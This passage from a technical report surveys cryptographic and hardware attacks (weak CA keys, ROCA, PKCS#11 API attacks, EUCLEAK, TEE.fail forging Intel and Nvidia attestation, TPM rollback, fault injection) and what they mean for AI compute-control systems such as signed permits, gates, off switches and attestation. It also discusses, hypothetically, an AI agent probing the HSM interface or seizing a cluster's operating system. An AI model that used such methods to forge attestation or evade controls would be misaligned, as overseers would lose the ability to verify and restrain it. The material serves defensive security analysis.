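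OpenNET reports that the high bytes of the weak keys were zero. A mistake in how the script handled a number's length or format could explain the loss of 47 of 48 bytes, though this is a guess. In late October eMudhra was still investigating and had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate as well.

eMudhra's incident report of 10 November revealed that private key material had passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer during the import, according to the anoni.net community's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline for the G1 root* (2026). Until then, it had looked as if the keys had become worthless without leaving the HSM. The same ceremony had produced eight RSA keys that weren't weak, but eMudhra revoked those too because it couldn't show that it had followed its own rules for transferring keys. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More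 CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) also blames the Python script.

The report offers no evidence that anyone copied the RSA keys, but they still lost trust. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome therefore decided to distrust new certificates from another eMudhra root after 16 November. A regulator would probably reason the same way about a permit key whose owner couldn't account for every copy.

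### Testing a new public key

The company in the running example could repeat eMudhra's mistake. The witnesses at its key ceremony confirm that the gate has the right public key, but that check would succeed even if the private key were an easily guessed number such as 4.

After copying the permit key to the spare, the company should also, with little extra work, have each HSM sign a test message. It should then verify both signatures with the public key recorded when the first HSM generated the key. If the copy contained different data, the spare's signature would fail verification. Checking against a recorded public key would probably also have exposed eMudhra's second set of keys before the root certified them.

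The company should also run the public key through a program that looks for weak keys, such as badkeys, which Böck develops. In November 2025 a user suggested that badkeys check for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Böck had a script that generated the keys for values up to 16, and he was already scanning the public database that contained eMudhra's certificates. He would have found the key with the private value 4 if he had added the script's output to the badkeys blocklist, but he was looking for a more elegant method that covered more values.

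One such method is baby-step giant-step. The checker writes the unknown private key as *d* = *im* + *j*, where *m* = 2^20 and *j* is smaller than *m*. The checker first stores the points 0*G*, *G*, 2*G* and so on up to (*m* − 1)*G*, then repeatedly subtracts *mG* from the public key and looks up each result in the table. A match after *i* subtractions gives both *i* and *j*. About a million table entries and a million subtractions cover every private key below 2^40, or 1.1 trillion possibilities.

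Neither method catches a key that is large but comes from a bad random number generator. A faulty generator with only 4 billion possible outputs can spread them over the whole range, so detecting such a key requires knowing about that particular fault.

### Weak keys from certified chips

ROCA, a flaw that researchers published in 2017, is a cleaner example of a key that fails without leaving its module. It affected RSA, in which the owner multiplies two large secret primes *p* and *q* and publishes the product *n*. Anyone who can factor *n* can compute the private key. Chips made by Infineon generated primes of the form

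*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes. This made it faster to find a prime, but it left far fewer primes to choose from.

The pattern is visible in the public key. For example, *M* includes the prime 11, and 65,537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Powers of 10 leave a remainder of only 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so *p*, *q* and *n* always do too. Only a fifth of ordinary RSA keys do. For the prime 37, the weak keys use only 3 of 36 possible remainders. Together the two tests wrongly flag one ordinary key in 60, and testing more primes makes such errors negligible.

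Nemec, Sys and colleagues, who found the flaw, estimated in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that factoring a weak 2,048-bit key would take one processor core at most about 140 years. An attacker who rented 10,000 cores could finish in about five days. The chips had FIPS 140-2 and other certificates, and the flaw had been in them since at least 2012, according to 808bits. Estonia suspended its national ID cards because of the flaw.

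808bits also describes a 2019 flaw that certification caused. The FIPS version of the YubiKey, a small security key, ran the required self-tests at power-on, which left predictable data in the buffer that supplied random numbers. As a result, up to 80 of the 256 bits in an ECDSA nonce were predictable. An attacker who knows a full nonce can compute the private key, and partial knowledge of several nonces can be enough. The ordinary version did not have this flaw. Yubico, the manufacturer, replaced the affected devices, but it could not ship the replacements until NIST certified the corrected firmware.

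In these two cases the module implemented a sound algorithm badly. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved for about a decade, was a flawed algorithm that modules could implement correctly and still pass every test. Many cryptographers suspected that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

### Forging an RSA signature without the key

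In September 2026 a team led from the University of California, San Diego, forged RSA signatures without extracting the module's key. RSA's arithmetic sometimes makes this possible.

To sign a number *m*, the HSM computes *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is the private exponent. Anyone can check that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *m*, where *e* is the public exponent. With *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, the signature of 2 is 18 and the signature of 3 is 42. Their product is 756, which is 41 modulo 55. The cube of 41 is 6 modulo 55, so 41 is a valid signature of 6, which the HSM never signed.

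Real systems prevent this by signing a padded hash, because the product of two padded hashes is almost never another padded hash. But PKCS#11, the usual interface to HSMs, also defines a "raw" RSA operation that leaves the padding to the caller, so an intruder who can use it can choose the numbers the HSM signs. In *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (2007), Joux, Naccache and Thomé showed that a caller who collects enough raw results on suitable numbers can later forge signatures on other numbers with less work than factoring *n*.

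That would undermine one of the main advantages of an HSM, because revoking stolen credentials would no longer stop the thief. A forger who had already collected enough results could keep forging signatures offline, and the HSM would have no record of them. The company should therefore disable raw RSA and let the HSM do the hashing and padding. Limiting the number of requests also helps, since the method needs a great many.

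Böck found RSA keys as weak as eMudhra's in the Linux version of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program. The software had swapped the public and private exponents, so the private exponent was always 65,537. An attacker would try that number first because nearly everyone uses it as the public exponent.

### What is known about P-256

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It did so because AI labs had privately disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography now in use, not because of a better quantum computer, according to *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026). The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the same day that the discoveries were not an immediate, widespread threat.

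The NSA's advisory tells operators to look for elliptic-curve systems that use curves other than P-384 and P-521, along with a few other kinds of algorithm. It recommends P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for root keys. It makes an exception for RSA-2048 in older systems but not for P-256. The official texts do not say that anyone has broken P-256.

Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting CAs' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Mozilla's cryptographers say nobody has told them what the discovery is, but they understand it to be a substantial advance that works on ordinary computers. They say it may pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

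The rest is inference or hearsay. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic libraries, concluded from the advisory that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, read it as a break of elliptic-curve systems, but "almost certainly not a break that exposes operational systems". He later said that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but that he didn't know the details.

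An earlier NSA advisory also set off speculation about a secret advance, according to an older article reposted by CryptoID, but no such advance became public. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned at the time that even modest progress would put the whole field at risk, starting with P-256. The present case is stronger because the browser makers are acting on it.

Google blocked eMudhra's keys in Chrome on the day it learned of them, but is giving P-256 CAs more than three months. It presumably doesn't expect criminals to forge P-256 signatures this winter, but a state or a large AI developer might be able to. The best known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 operations, and one analyst cited by Petersson speculates that a new one might take between 2^64 and 2^85. A licence is meant to restrain the operators of large computing clusters. If one with 100,000 GPUs did a billion attack operations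 a second on each GPU, it would need about two days for 2^64 operations and 12,000 years for 2^85.

The company should probably treat P-256 as unsafe for new long-lived keys and replace existing long-lived P-256 keys on a schedule. Hiding a public key would not remove the need to replace it, because an attacker can compute the possible public keys from an ECDSA signature and its message.

### What a broken curve would do to an AI control system

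| Use of signatures | What an attacker could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Sign a permit for any address and any size | Give the gate a new public key for a different algorithm |
| Logs | Sign a false history and date it last year | Sign the current root with a new algorithm, and compare old roots with auditors' copies |
| Secure boot | Sign firmware that ignores the rules | Replace the chip, if its public key is in permanent memory |
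| Attestation | Report approved software while running something else | Issue new device keys, which may be impossible if the old ones are in fuses |

Permits would be the easiest to repair. Until they were repaired, nonces and expiry times would give no protection, because the attacker could put the right nonce and a late expiry time into a forged permit. The gate could still limit the loss by enforcing a cap on total traffic, whatever the permits allow.

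A faster attack on elliptic curves could let someone forge the log's signatures, but it would not weaken SHA-256, so the hashes in the Merkle tree would still expose any change. Auditors could check the company's version of the log against signed roots they had saved earlier. Without saved roots, they could no longer tell a genuine old root from a new forgery.

The damage to secure boot or attestation depends on which key the attacker breaks. If breaking each key takes weeks of computing, a single GPU's attestation key is a poor target. The manufacturer's firmware key is a much better one, because breaking it would work against every chip that trusts it. Petrie's proposed off switch has the same weakness, since the authority's public key is part of the circuit. His blocks that compare shared secret bits would still work.

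A break would also expose some encrypted data. Two machines often use elliptic curves to agree on a session key, so an eavesdropper who recorded a transfer of the model's weights in 2026 might be able to decrypt it years later, even if the machines had switched to a new algorithm by then.

### Three replacements for ECDSA

NIST has approved three kinds of post-quantum signature. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA and stateful hash-based signatures, such as LMS, rely only on hash functions. The stateful signatures are smaller, but the signer has to keep track of which parts of the key it has used.

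The table uses one common version of each. The three don't offer exactly the same level of security, and the hash counts are estimates from the standards' parameters.

| | ECDSA (P-256) | ML-DSA-65 | SLH-DSA-128s | LMS, height 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 64 bytes | 1,952 bytes | 32 bytes | 56 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 1,772 bytes |
| Signing | Well under 1 ms | Usually under 1 ms | About 2 million hashes | About 4,000 hashes |
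| Checking | Well under 1 ms | Usually under 1 ms | About 2,000 hashes | About 4,000 hashes |
| Signatures per key | No practical limit | No practical limit | No practical limit | 1,048,576 |
| State to keep | None | None | None | The next unused position |

At 10 million hashes a second, an SLH-DSA signature takes about 0.2 seconds to make and 0.2 milliseconds to check. That suits firmware, which a manufacturer signs once and millions of devices check. A faster version needs only about 100,000 hashes to sign, but its signatures are 17,088 bytes long.

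LMS needs state because of how it signs each digit, a number between 0 and 255. The signer starts with a secret number and hashes it 255 times to get a public value. To sign the digit 100, the signer reveals the result after 100 hashes. The gate hashes that result another 155 times and compares the output with the public value. Anyone can hash further to get the values for 101 or 102, but nobody can reverse a hash to get the value for 99. Extra check digits stop a forger from hashing forward to sign a higher digit, because raising a message digit lowers the check value.

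One signature is therefore safe, but if the signer uses the same chains for two messages, a forger can take the earlier of the two revealed points on each chain and may be able to combine them into a signature on a third message. LMS prepares 2^20 sets of chains, joins them in a Merkle tree and uses each set once.

Backups then become dangerous. If the company copies the LMS key to its spare HSM in March and the main HSM fails in June, the spare would start from the March position and reuse the chains the main HSM used in those three months. NIST requires the key to stay in hardware that doesn't export it, so the company should generate a separate key in each HSM and have the gate accept both.

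An LMS key can also run out, because it can make only a fixed number of signatures. At 200 permits a day, one key lasts 14 years. If the HSM signed a new log root every second, the key would last 12 days. An authority that made 23,000 signatures a second for embedded off switches would use it up in 46 seconds.

ML-DSA seems the best choice for permits, although it is less proven than hashing. In late 2026 an internal Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-DSA and the related key-agreement method ML-KEM. *A Theoretical Attack with a Practical Lesson for Chip Security*, published in Design & Reuse by Scott Best and Paul Karazuba of the chip-security company Rambus, reports that independent researchers judged the attack completely impractical. The article treats this result as the answer to the recent speculation about a break. But an attack on lattices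 would be an odd reason for the NSA to hurry people away from elliptic curves, so it probably doesn't explain the advice on P-256.

The company can avoid relying on either algorithm alone by requiring two signatures on each permit, one with P-384 and one with ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. The pair is 3,405 bytes and the gate checks it only once per permit, so 200 permits a day add less than a megabyte. For the gate's bitstream and firmware, SLH-DSA is attractive because updates are rare and the 32-byte public key may have to last for the life of the device.

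Best and Karazuba recommend building chips so that their algorithms can change. This is sensible for the gate, but anyone who can change the algorithm can also choose a weak one, so a change should require the same three-of-five approval as a new bitstream.

### Commands that are safe only one at a time

A strong key and a sound algorithm don't help if an attacker can get the HSM to reveal the key. Anderson's team never got through the hardware of the IBM 4758, but his Cambridge colleague Mike Bond found a way through its banking software. Bond and Anderson's *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2001) describes this kind of attack.

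IBM's software gave every key a type. A PIN key computes customers' PINs, so the module would use it only inside a few special commands, whereas a data key encrypts whatever the caller supplies. When one bank sent a key to another, the software combined the transport key *W* with a public number for the type of the key being sent, then encrypted that key under the result. It combined them using XOR, which gives 1 wherever two strings of bits differ.

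Several officers entered *W* in parts, which the module also combined with XOR. The last officer could therefore change *W* by any chosen amount without knowing *W*. With four-bit numbers, let *W* be 1010, the PIN type 0011 and the data type 0101. The officer XORs the difference between the types, 0110, into the last part, and the module stores 1100 instead of 1010. The officer then imports a PIN key but labels it a data key. The module computes 1100 XOR 0101 = 1001, which matches the correct value for a PIN key, 1010 XOR 0011, so the import succeeds. The officer can then use the PIN key as a data key to compute any customer's PIN.

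Each command did what IBM's manual described. The fault came from using the commands in a sequence that the designers had not considered.

Bond and Richard Clayton later extracted keys from a 4758 with 20 minutes of access, permission to combine key parts, and about two days of computing on a $995 FPGA board. The attack relied partly on creating many keys and searching for all of them at once. With 16,384 keys, the search finds the first one after about 2^42 attempts, compared with up to 2^56 for a single 56-bit key. IBM released corrected software in early 2002.

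PKCS#11 had related problems. A key that can both wrap other keys and decrypt ordinary data exposes secrets. Forbidding that combination on a single key isn't enough, because older formats didn't store a wrapped key's attributes with it. A caller could import the same key twice, once with permission to wrap and once with permission to decrypt.

Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues tested how common this was in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010). Their program, Tookan, worked out which commands a device supported, searched a model of them for a harmful sequence, and tried that sequence on the device. Nine of 17 commercial tokens were vulnerable, and the other eight offered very few functions. They also published a secure configuration. PKCS#11 now has an attribute that lets a key leave the device only when encrypted with a wrapping key that an administrator has marked as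 trusted, but the owner has to set this attribute.

An AI agent with access to the interface could run a search like Tookan's and persist with it. The server in the running example only needs to submit a permit for signing, so the company should not let the server's account create, import, wrap or decrypt anything.

### Bugs in the firmware

Limiting the commands does not fix bugs in the code that reads them. At Black Hat 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana presented an attack on an HSM from a large vendor whose customers include banks and cloud providers. Both worked at Ledger Donjon, the security team of the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger.

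The researchers first used the vendor's own development kit to run their code inside a test HSM. They then sent huge numbers of malformed commands to its PKCS#11 software and watched for crashes. Some crashes came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the space reserved for it can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess data can often take over the program. The researchers then confirmed that the bugs could also be exploited from outside the HSM without a password, and used them to read all the keys and administrator credentials.

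They also found a mistake in how the HSM checked firmware signatures, which let them install altered firmware with a back door that survived later updates. The vendor released corrected firmware after they reported the flaws.

An update would therefore have fixed the vulnerabilities in an uncompromised HSM, but it might not have removed an attacker's changes from one that was already compromised. After an intrusion, the owner of such an HSM would do better to replace it and its keys. An attestation report wouldn't prove that the HSM was clean if the altered firmware could produce that report.

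Network rules reduce the exposure, because an intruder has to reach the HSM to send it a malformed command. In the running example, only the permit server should be able to reach it. But AI agents use that server, so the company still has to install fixes quickly. Certification can delay this, since approval of new firmware has often taken 12 to 18 months, according to 808bits. If no contract requires a current certificate, a company should install the corrected firmware and accept running without one until the firmware is approved.

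## Physical attacks on processors, memory and enclosures

Firmware updates don't protect the company from somebody who can take a server apart. Such an attacker can measure what a chip gives off while it works, tap a bus (the wires that carry data between chips), disturb a chip to cause an error they can exploit, or open its package and touch the circuits. Any of these can expose a long, random key that couldn't be obtained through software.

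| Access | What the attacker exploits | Main countermeasures | What carries over to other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing emissions | Power use, radio waves or timing that vary with the key | Code that behaves the same way for every key, and distance | The method, but each key needs its own measurement |
| Tapping a bus | Data and commands on exposed wires | Encryption that never repeats, and an enclosure around both chips | The method, and sometimes a key that can vouch for any machine |
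| Disturbing a chip | A skipped step or a wrong result | Voltage sensors, and doing important steps twice | The method, for chips of the same design |
| Opening the package | Direct contact with wires and memory | Meshes, zeroisation and a different key in each device | Knowledge of the layout, and any key that devices share |

### Listening to a secure element

A chip's radio emissions change with the calculations it performs. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) used these emissions to extract private keys from the YubiKey 5, a small device used to log in to websites. The YubiKey 5 keeps its keys in a secure element, a chip meant to protect secrets even from an attacker who has the chip. Infineon made the chip and wrote the code that produced its ECDSA signatures.

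The leak came from the step that computes *k*⁻¹ from the secret nonce *k*. Infineon's code used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds the inverse by repeated division with remainders. In the earlier example, with *n* = 101 and *k* = 5, there are two divisions: 101 = 20 × 5 + 1 and 5 = 5 × 1 + 0. With *k* = 62 there are seven. Anyone who learns the quotients can work back to the nonce, since 20 and 5 give 20 + 1/5 = 101/5, which is *n*/*k*. The time each division took depended on its numbers, and Roche could determine those times from the emissions, though he couldn't read the quotients directly.

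Infineon tried to hide the nonce by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was short enough for an attacker to try every possible value. An attacker who recovers the nonce can compute the private key.

An attacker needs a few minutes with the YubiKey and about €10,000 of equipment. The attacker has to open the plastic case but not the chip's own package. Roche measured the YubiKey with an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but is confident that the one in the €10,000 setup would have been enough. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche expects that better software could cut it to under an hour.

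Finding the flaw took two years, with long breaks. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that NCC Group, a security company, then reproduced the attack in two weeks. The first attack on a design therefore takes much more work than later ones. A key extracted from one YubiKey can't be used for another, because each device generates its own.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, despite about 80 evaluations at the two most demanding levels of attack testing under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working patch. Yubico had already switched to its own code in May.

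An attacker who learns only part of each nonce can sometimes recover the private key, as with the 2019 YubiKey flaw. If every signature leaks 8 of its nonce's 256 bits, 32 signatures leak 256 bits in total, as many as the private key contains. Lattice methods can usually find the key with a few more signatures. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), which describes a power side channel linked to a processor's sleep, notes that earlier physical attacks on ECDSA relied on flaws that aren't present in constant-time code, which takes the same steps whatever the secret is.

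In the running example, an intruder on the permit server could request signatures while an accomplice held a probe near the HSM. Limiting requests would do little against a flaw like EUCLEAK, which an attacker can exploit with only a few minutes of measurements. The locked cabinet would protect the key better because it keeps probes at a distance, and Roche's small probe fails if it is too far from the chip.

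### Three attacks on the memory bus

A TEE encrypts its data in main memory because anyone who opens the server can reach the connections to the memory modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can read or change the signals.

Encryption doesn't hide everything that travels between the processor and memory. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could follow a protected program's memory use through the addresses, which the processor sent unencrypted. Equipment for intercepting this traffic was considered expensive, at around $170,000, but three attacks in 2025 brought the cost down to $1,000 or less.

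| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research teams | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik LLC |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| What the interposer does | Reads encrypted data | Redirects addresses | Reads encrypted data |
| Cost | Up to $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Intel processors affected | Third-generation Xeon | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 |

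The cost range for the two DDR4 attacks comes from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, and the €50 figure from KU Leuven.

Battering RAM makes two addresses map to the same memory cells. The attacker can then read and change protected data through an address that the processor treats as ordinary. Intel and AMD had released software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but these left the underlying hardware exposed.

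For its newer processors, Intel (2025) recommends a memory mode that checks whether data has been altered. This can help against Battering RAM, but it probably does nothing against WireTap or TEE.fail, since both can succeed without altering any data.

### How TEE.fail obtained an Intel attestation key

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An attacker monitoring the memory bus can't read a value directly but can tell when it appears again at that address. If the attacker knows which values a program may use, they can build a dictionary of the corresponding ciphertexts and use it to identify later values.

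To compute *kG* quickly, an ECDSA program first stores a table of small multiples of *G*. It then works through the nonce *k* a few bits at a time and fetches the matching multiple for each group. With groups of 4 bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit nonce requires 64 fetches. An observer who recognises the ciphertext of each fetched entry learns the whole nonce and can then compute the private key from that one signature.

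Constant-time code doesn't prevent this. It can hide which address the program needs by reading every entry in the table, but the chosen value still passes over the bus. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also extracted signing keys from constant-time ECDSA code on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but the feature doesn't hide memory-bus signals from an interposer.

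The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, and recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser. This equipment could record only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. The attacker therefore needs control of the operating system as well as access to the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, presumably not counting the time needed to build the equipment.

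Attestation for both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and the newer TDX, depends on a single Intel-signed program that holds a key for certifying the machine's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They then certified their own attestation keys, which let them sign reports about any software on any computer.

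A stolen certification key is much more useful to a thief than a key stolen from a YubiKey. The thief can use it to vouch for a thousand unprotected machines if the verifier checks only that the certificate is genuine. Intel could revoke the certificate if it knew about the theft, but the original machine keeps working normally, so nobody may notice.

An attack on one machine does more damage when many machines share a key. In Secret, a blockchain network, every validating node holds the same master key inside SGX. The researchers extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the network's master key.

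### Passing Nvidia's attestation without protection

Chuang and colleagues also tested the CPU and GPU reports that Nvidia's confidential computing needs, using applications built with dstack, a tool for running software inside TDX. They forged the CPU's report with the stolen Intel key. For the GPU, they presented a genuine report from a different computer as their own. An application for running code notebooks and a front end for a language model both passed attestation while running with no TEE protection.

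The researchers used the weakness mentioned earlier, that valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two are in the same machine. They therefore didn't need to steal a key from Nvidia or break into a GPU. A cryptographic link between the two devices may not prove that they share a machine, because a forged CPU report could also contain false claims about the link.

In the running example, the HSM releases the decryption key for the model's weights to any machine with two matching reports. An operator with a stolen Intel key could receive the decryption key in ordinary, readable memory and copy the model. An inspector relying on the same reports might see approved training code while the cluster was running something else.

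### When "out of scope" is an adequate reply

Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their TEEs will stop physical attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption does not protect against an attacker with physical access who alters or replays data. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel takes the same position on the DDR5 attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

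Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a software update wouldn't solve the problem. Randomized encryption would hide repeated values, but it needs extra storage. For example, if every 64-byte block had its own 8-byte counter, a server with 1 terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes for the counters. Intel's older SGX design for PCs had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory.

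The companies' reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts whoever guards the machine. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider mostly worries about remote intruders and other customers, who can't install an interposer. The bank still depends on the provider's locks and staff checks, because a dishonest technician might need only a few minutes with the machine if an accomplice already controlled the operating system.

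The reply is inadequate for a licence or treaty meant to restrain the operator, because the operator owns the servers, controls the operating system and can take as long as it likes. Many blockchain networks have the same problem because anyone can join with their own hardware. Since the disclosure, some have started to check a machine's location or accept only listed processors.

An AI agent might take over the operating system on the company's own cluster, but it would need a person to fit the interposer. The company should therefore treat unexplained physical access to a server as a possible attack on the keys inside it, even if the server works perfectly afterwards.

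### Turning back a PIN counter

In November 2026, researchers at Technische Universität Berlin published an attack on a different bus. Most modern PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and supports security checks at start-up. It can be a separate chip or firmware inside the processor. Windows accepts PINs as short as four digits because the TPM limits wrong guesses. Under Microsoft's documented defaults, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every 10 minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 69 days.

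A firmware TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it keeps an encrypted count of wrong guesses on a separate flash chip. An attacker can't read or edit the count but can copy the encrypted data before guessing and write it back afterwards, which restores the old count.

Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, tried this rollback on nine PCs. Seven detected the old data, but two AMD desktops, with Ryzen 5 3600 and Ryzen 5 9600X processors, accepted it. Some newer PCs guard against such rollbacks with a flash-chip counter that can only go up, but the researchers defeated this protection on two laptops with a cheap interposer.

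On an HP OmniBook 3 with an AMD processor, the firmware sent the flash chip a request to increment the counter but never checked the result. The interposer blocked the request and reported success. On a Framework Laptop 13 with an Intel processor, the researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage of the Winbond flash chip, which then revealed the secret key that authenticates its counter values. This took about a second and had to be done only once because the laptop used the same session key at every start.

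| | Windows Hello login, HP OmniBook 3 | BitLocker disk encryption, Framework Laptop 13 |
|---|---|---|
| PIN length | 4 digits | 6 digits |
| Measured speed | 236 guesses in 57 minutes | 236 guesses in 6 minutes 55 seconds |
| Every PIN, with the documented lockout | 69 days | 19 years |
| Every PIN, with the attack | 40 hours | 20 days |

The last two rows are calculations. The researchers had chosen the PINs themselves and started guessing close to them. The 57 minutes exclude 22 minutes when their script was stuck. The attack may save more time than the table shows, because both laptops actually allowed only one guess every two hours once locked. At that rate, trying every four-digit PIN would take 833 days.

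The researchers expect the OmniBook attack to work on every AMD PC that uses these counters, until AMD changes the firmware. AMD confirmed the flaw on 17 November and plans fixes for most of its affected chips by February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). Winbond was considering a new version of its chip. Microsoft agreed to raise its recommended minimum length for Hello PINs to six digits, which would lengthen the attack from 40 hours to 168 days.

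AI control systems also depend on counts that must not go backwards. An HSM that signs with LMS would reuse parts of its key if somebody restored an old record of which parts it had used. A chip that stored its minimum firmware version in external flash memory could similarly accept old firmware with a known flaw. Such records belong inside the protected enclosure, or in memory where each bit can physically change only once.

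Another weakness of the flash chips is that their counters return to zero after about 4.3 billion increases, and the standard doesn't say what should happen at that point. Macronix, another manufacturer, dismissed the attack as impractical because reaching that point would take about 680 years at the normal minimum interval between updates. The researchers reached it in about six weeks by ignoring that interval. Estimates based on normal use are therefore a poor guide to what an operator could do with equipment connected directly to the chip.

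### Making a chip miscalculate

A voltage glitch exposed the Winbond chip's key, apparently by interrupting the step that should have cleared the key from a readable part of memory. Faults can also reveal a key by corrupting a calculation.

RSA provides a simple example. Many devices save time by computing a signature separately modulo the two secret primes and then combining the results. Take *n* = 5 × 11 = 55 again, with the public exponent 3, for which the correct signature of 2 is 18. Suppose a fault spoils only the calculation modulo 11, and the device returns 8. The attacker cubes 8 and gets 512, which is 17 modulo 55, whereas the correct signature would have given 2. The difference between 17 and 2 is 15, and the largest number that divides both 15 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. The same method works on a 3,072-bit key, and one faulty signature can be enough.

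A module can prevent this by checking each signature with the public key before releasing it. The IBM 4765's paired processors and voltage sensors also guard against faults. Written requirements are less reliable than these safeguards. The industry standard for these flash counters requires counter increments to withstand power glitches, and Winbond's data sheet repeats the requirement almost word for word.

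The equipment for a physical attack can be cheap. TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* describes a 2023 attack that used about $200 of hardware and hours of access to make AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors accept false information. An attacker can practise on one chip and then use the same method on others of that design, although it may need some adjustment for each.

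The gate in the running example would be an attractive target because it checks each permit's signature only once. A fault at that moment might make the gate accept a forged permit and stay open until 6 pm. The gate should check the signature twice, with separate circuits, and repeat the check while the permit is in use. An attacker would have to cause the right fault in thousands of separate blocks to defeat Petrie's off switch.

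### Opening the package

The most direct attack is to remove the material around a chip to expose its circuits. Specialists can then probe wires with fine needles, cut or reconnect them with a focused ion beam, or examine memory cells under a microscope. The work usually takes much longer than tapping a bus and can destroy the chip. The machines are expensive, but laboratories rent them out.

The H100 GPU's main memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot where an interposer like TEE.fail's would fit. Someone who wanted to read that memory directly, or the private key in the chip's fuses, would probably have to open the package.

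Unlike a thief with one stolen device, an AI operator can destroy many GPUs while learning how to extract a key. An operator with 10,000 GPUs could ruin 100 of them and lose only 1% of its capacity. Nvidia gives each GPU a different key, so extracting one wouldn't reveal the others. But the operator could use the extracted key to forge reports for many GPUs that don't exist, unless the verifier detected the same identity in several places at once.

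Manufacturers can cover the chip's surface with a fine metal mesh, scramble the layout and keep secrets only in memory that loses its contents when the power is cut. A key burned into fuses can't have that last protection, since it has to survive power cuts. Fuses are therefore a poor place for a secret that many chips share.

### The evidence on HSM enclosures

An attacker would have to get through a high-end HSM's mesh without setting off the alarm before fitting anything like TEE.fail's interposer. The recent attacks described above faced no such barrier. The researchers worked on a memory slot, a flash chip on a mainboard and a secure element in a plastic case.

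Most public attacks on products sold as HSMs have bypassed the enclosure by sending commands, as Bond's and the Ledger researchers' did. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that EUCLEAK may also affect the YubiHSM 2, depending on its settings. The YubiHSM 2 is a tiny USB device, so this weakness would be little evidence of how well a module inside a mesh resists attack.

Some of the early meshes failed. But there seems to be no public report of anyone extracting keys through the enclosure of the 4758, whose printed mesh Anderson's team attacked for years, or of its successors. This is fairly good evidence that these enclosures would stop a criminal group, which would probably rely on published methods and have few modules to practise on.

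The lack of a published attack is much weaker evidence that a state cannot break an HSM, because a state that found a method would keep it secret. Suppose an analyst sees a 30% chance that a particular state can break a certain HSM, and a 5% chance that the public would know if it could. Hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 29%. EUCLEAK shows that even an attack one researcher can find with moderately priced equipment may go unreported for years, since the public record contained no such attack on Infineon's chips for 14 years.

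A state can also buy more modules to practice on. If each attempt on a new module had a 5% chance of revealing a working method, a university with three modules would have a 14% chance of finding one, while a state with 50 would have a 92% chance. The state would probably learn from its failures too. IBM's modules disable themselves permanently after an alarm, so each failed attempt uses up a module, which is expensive for a university but hardly matters to a state.

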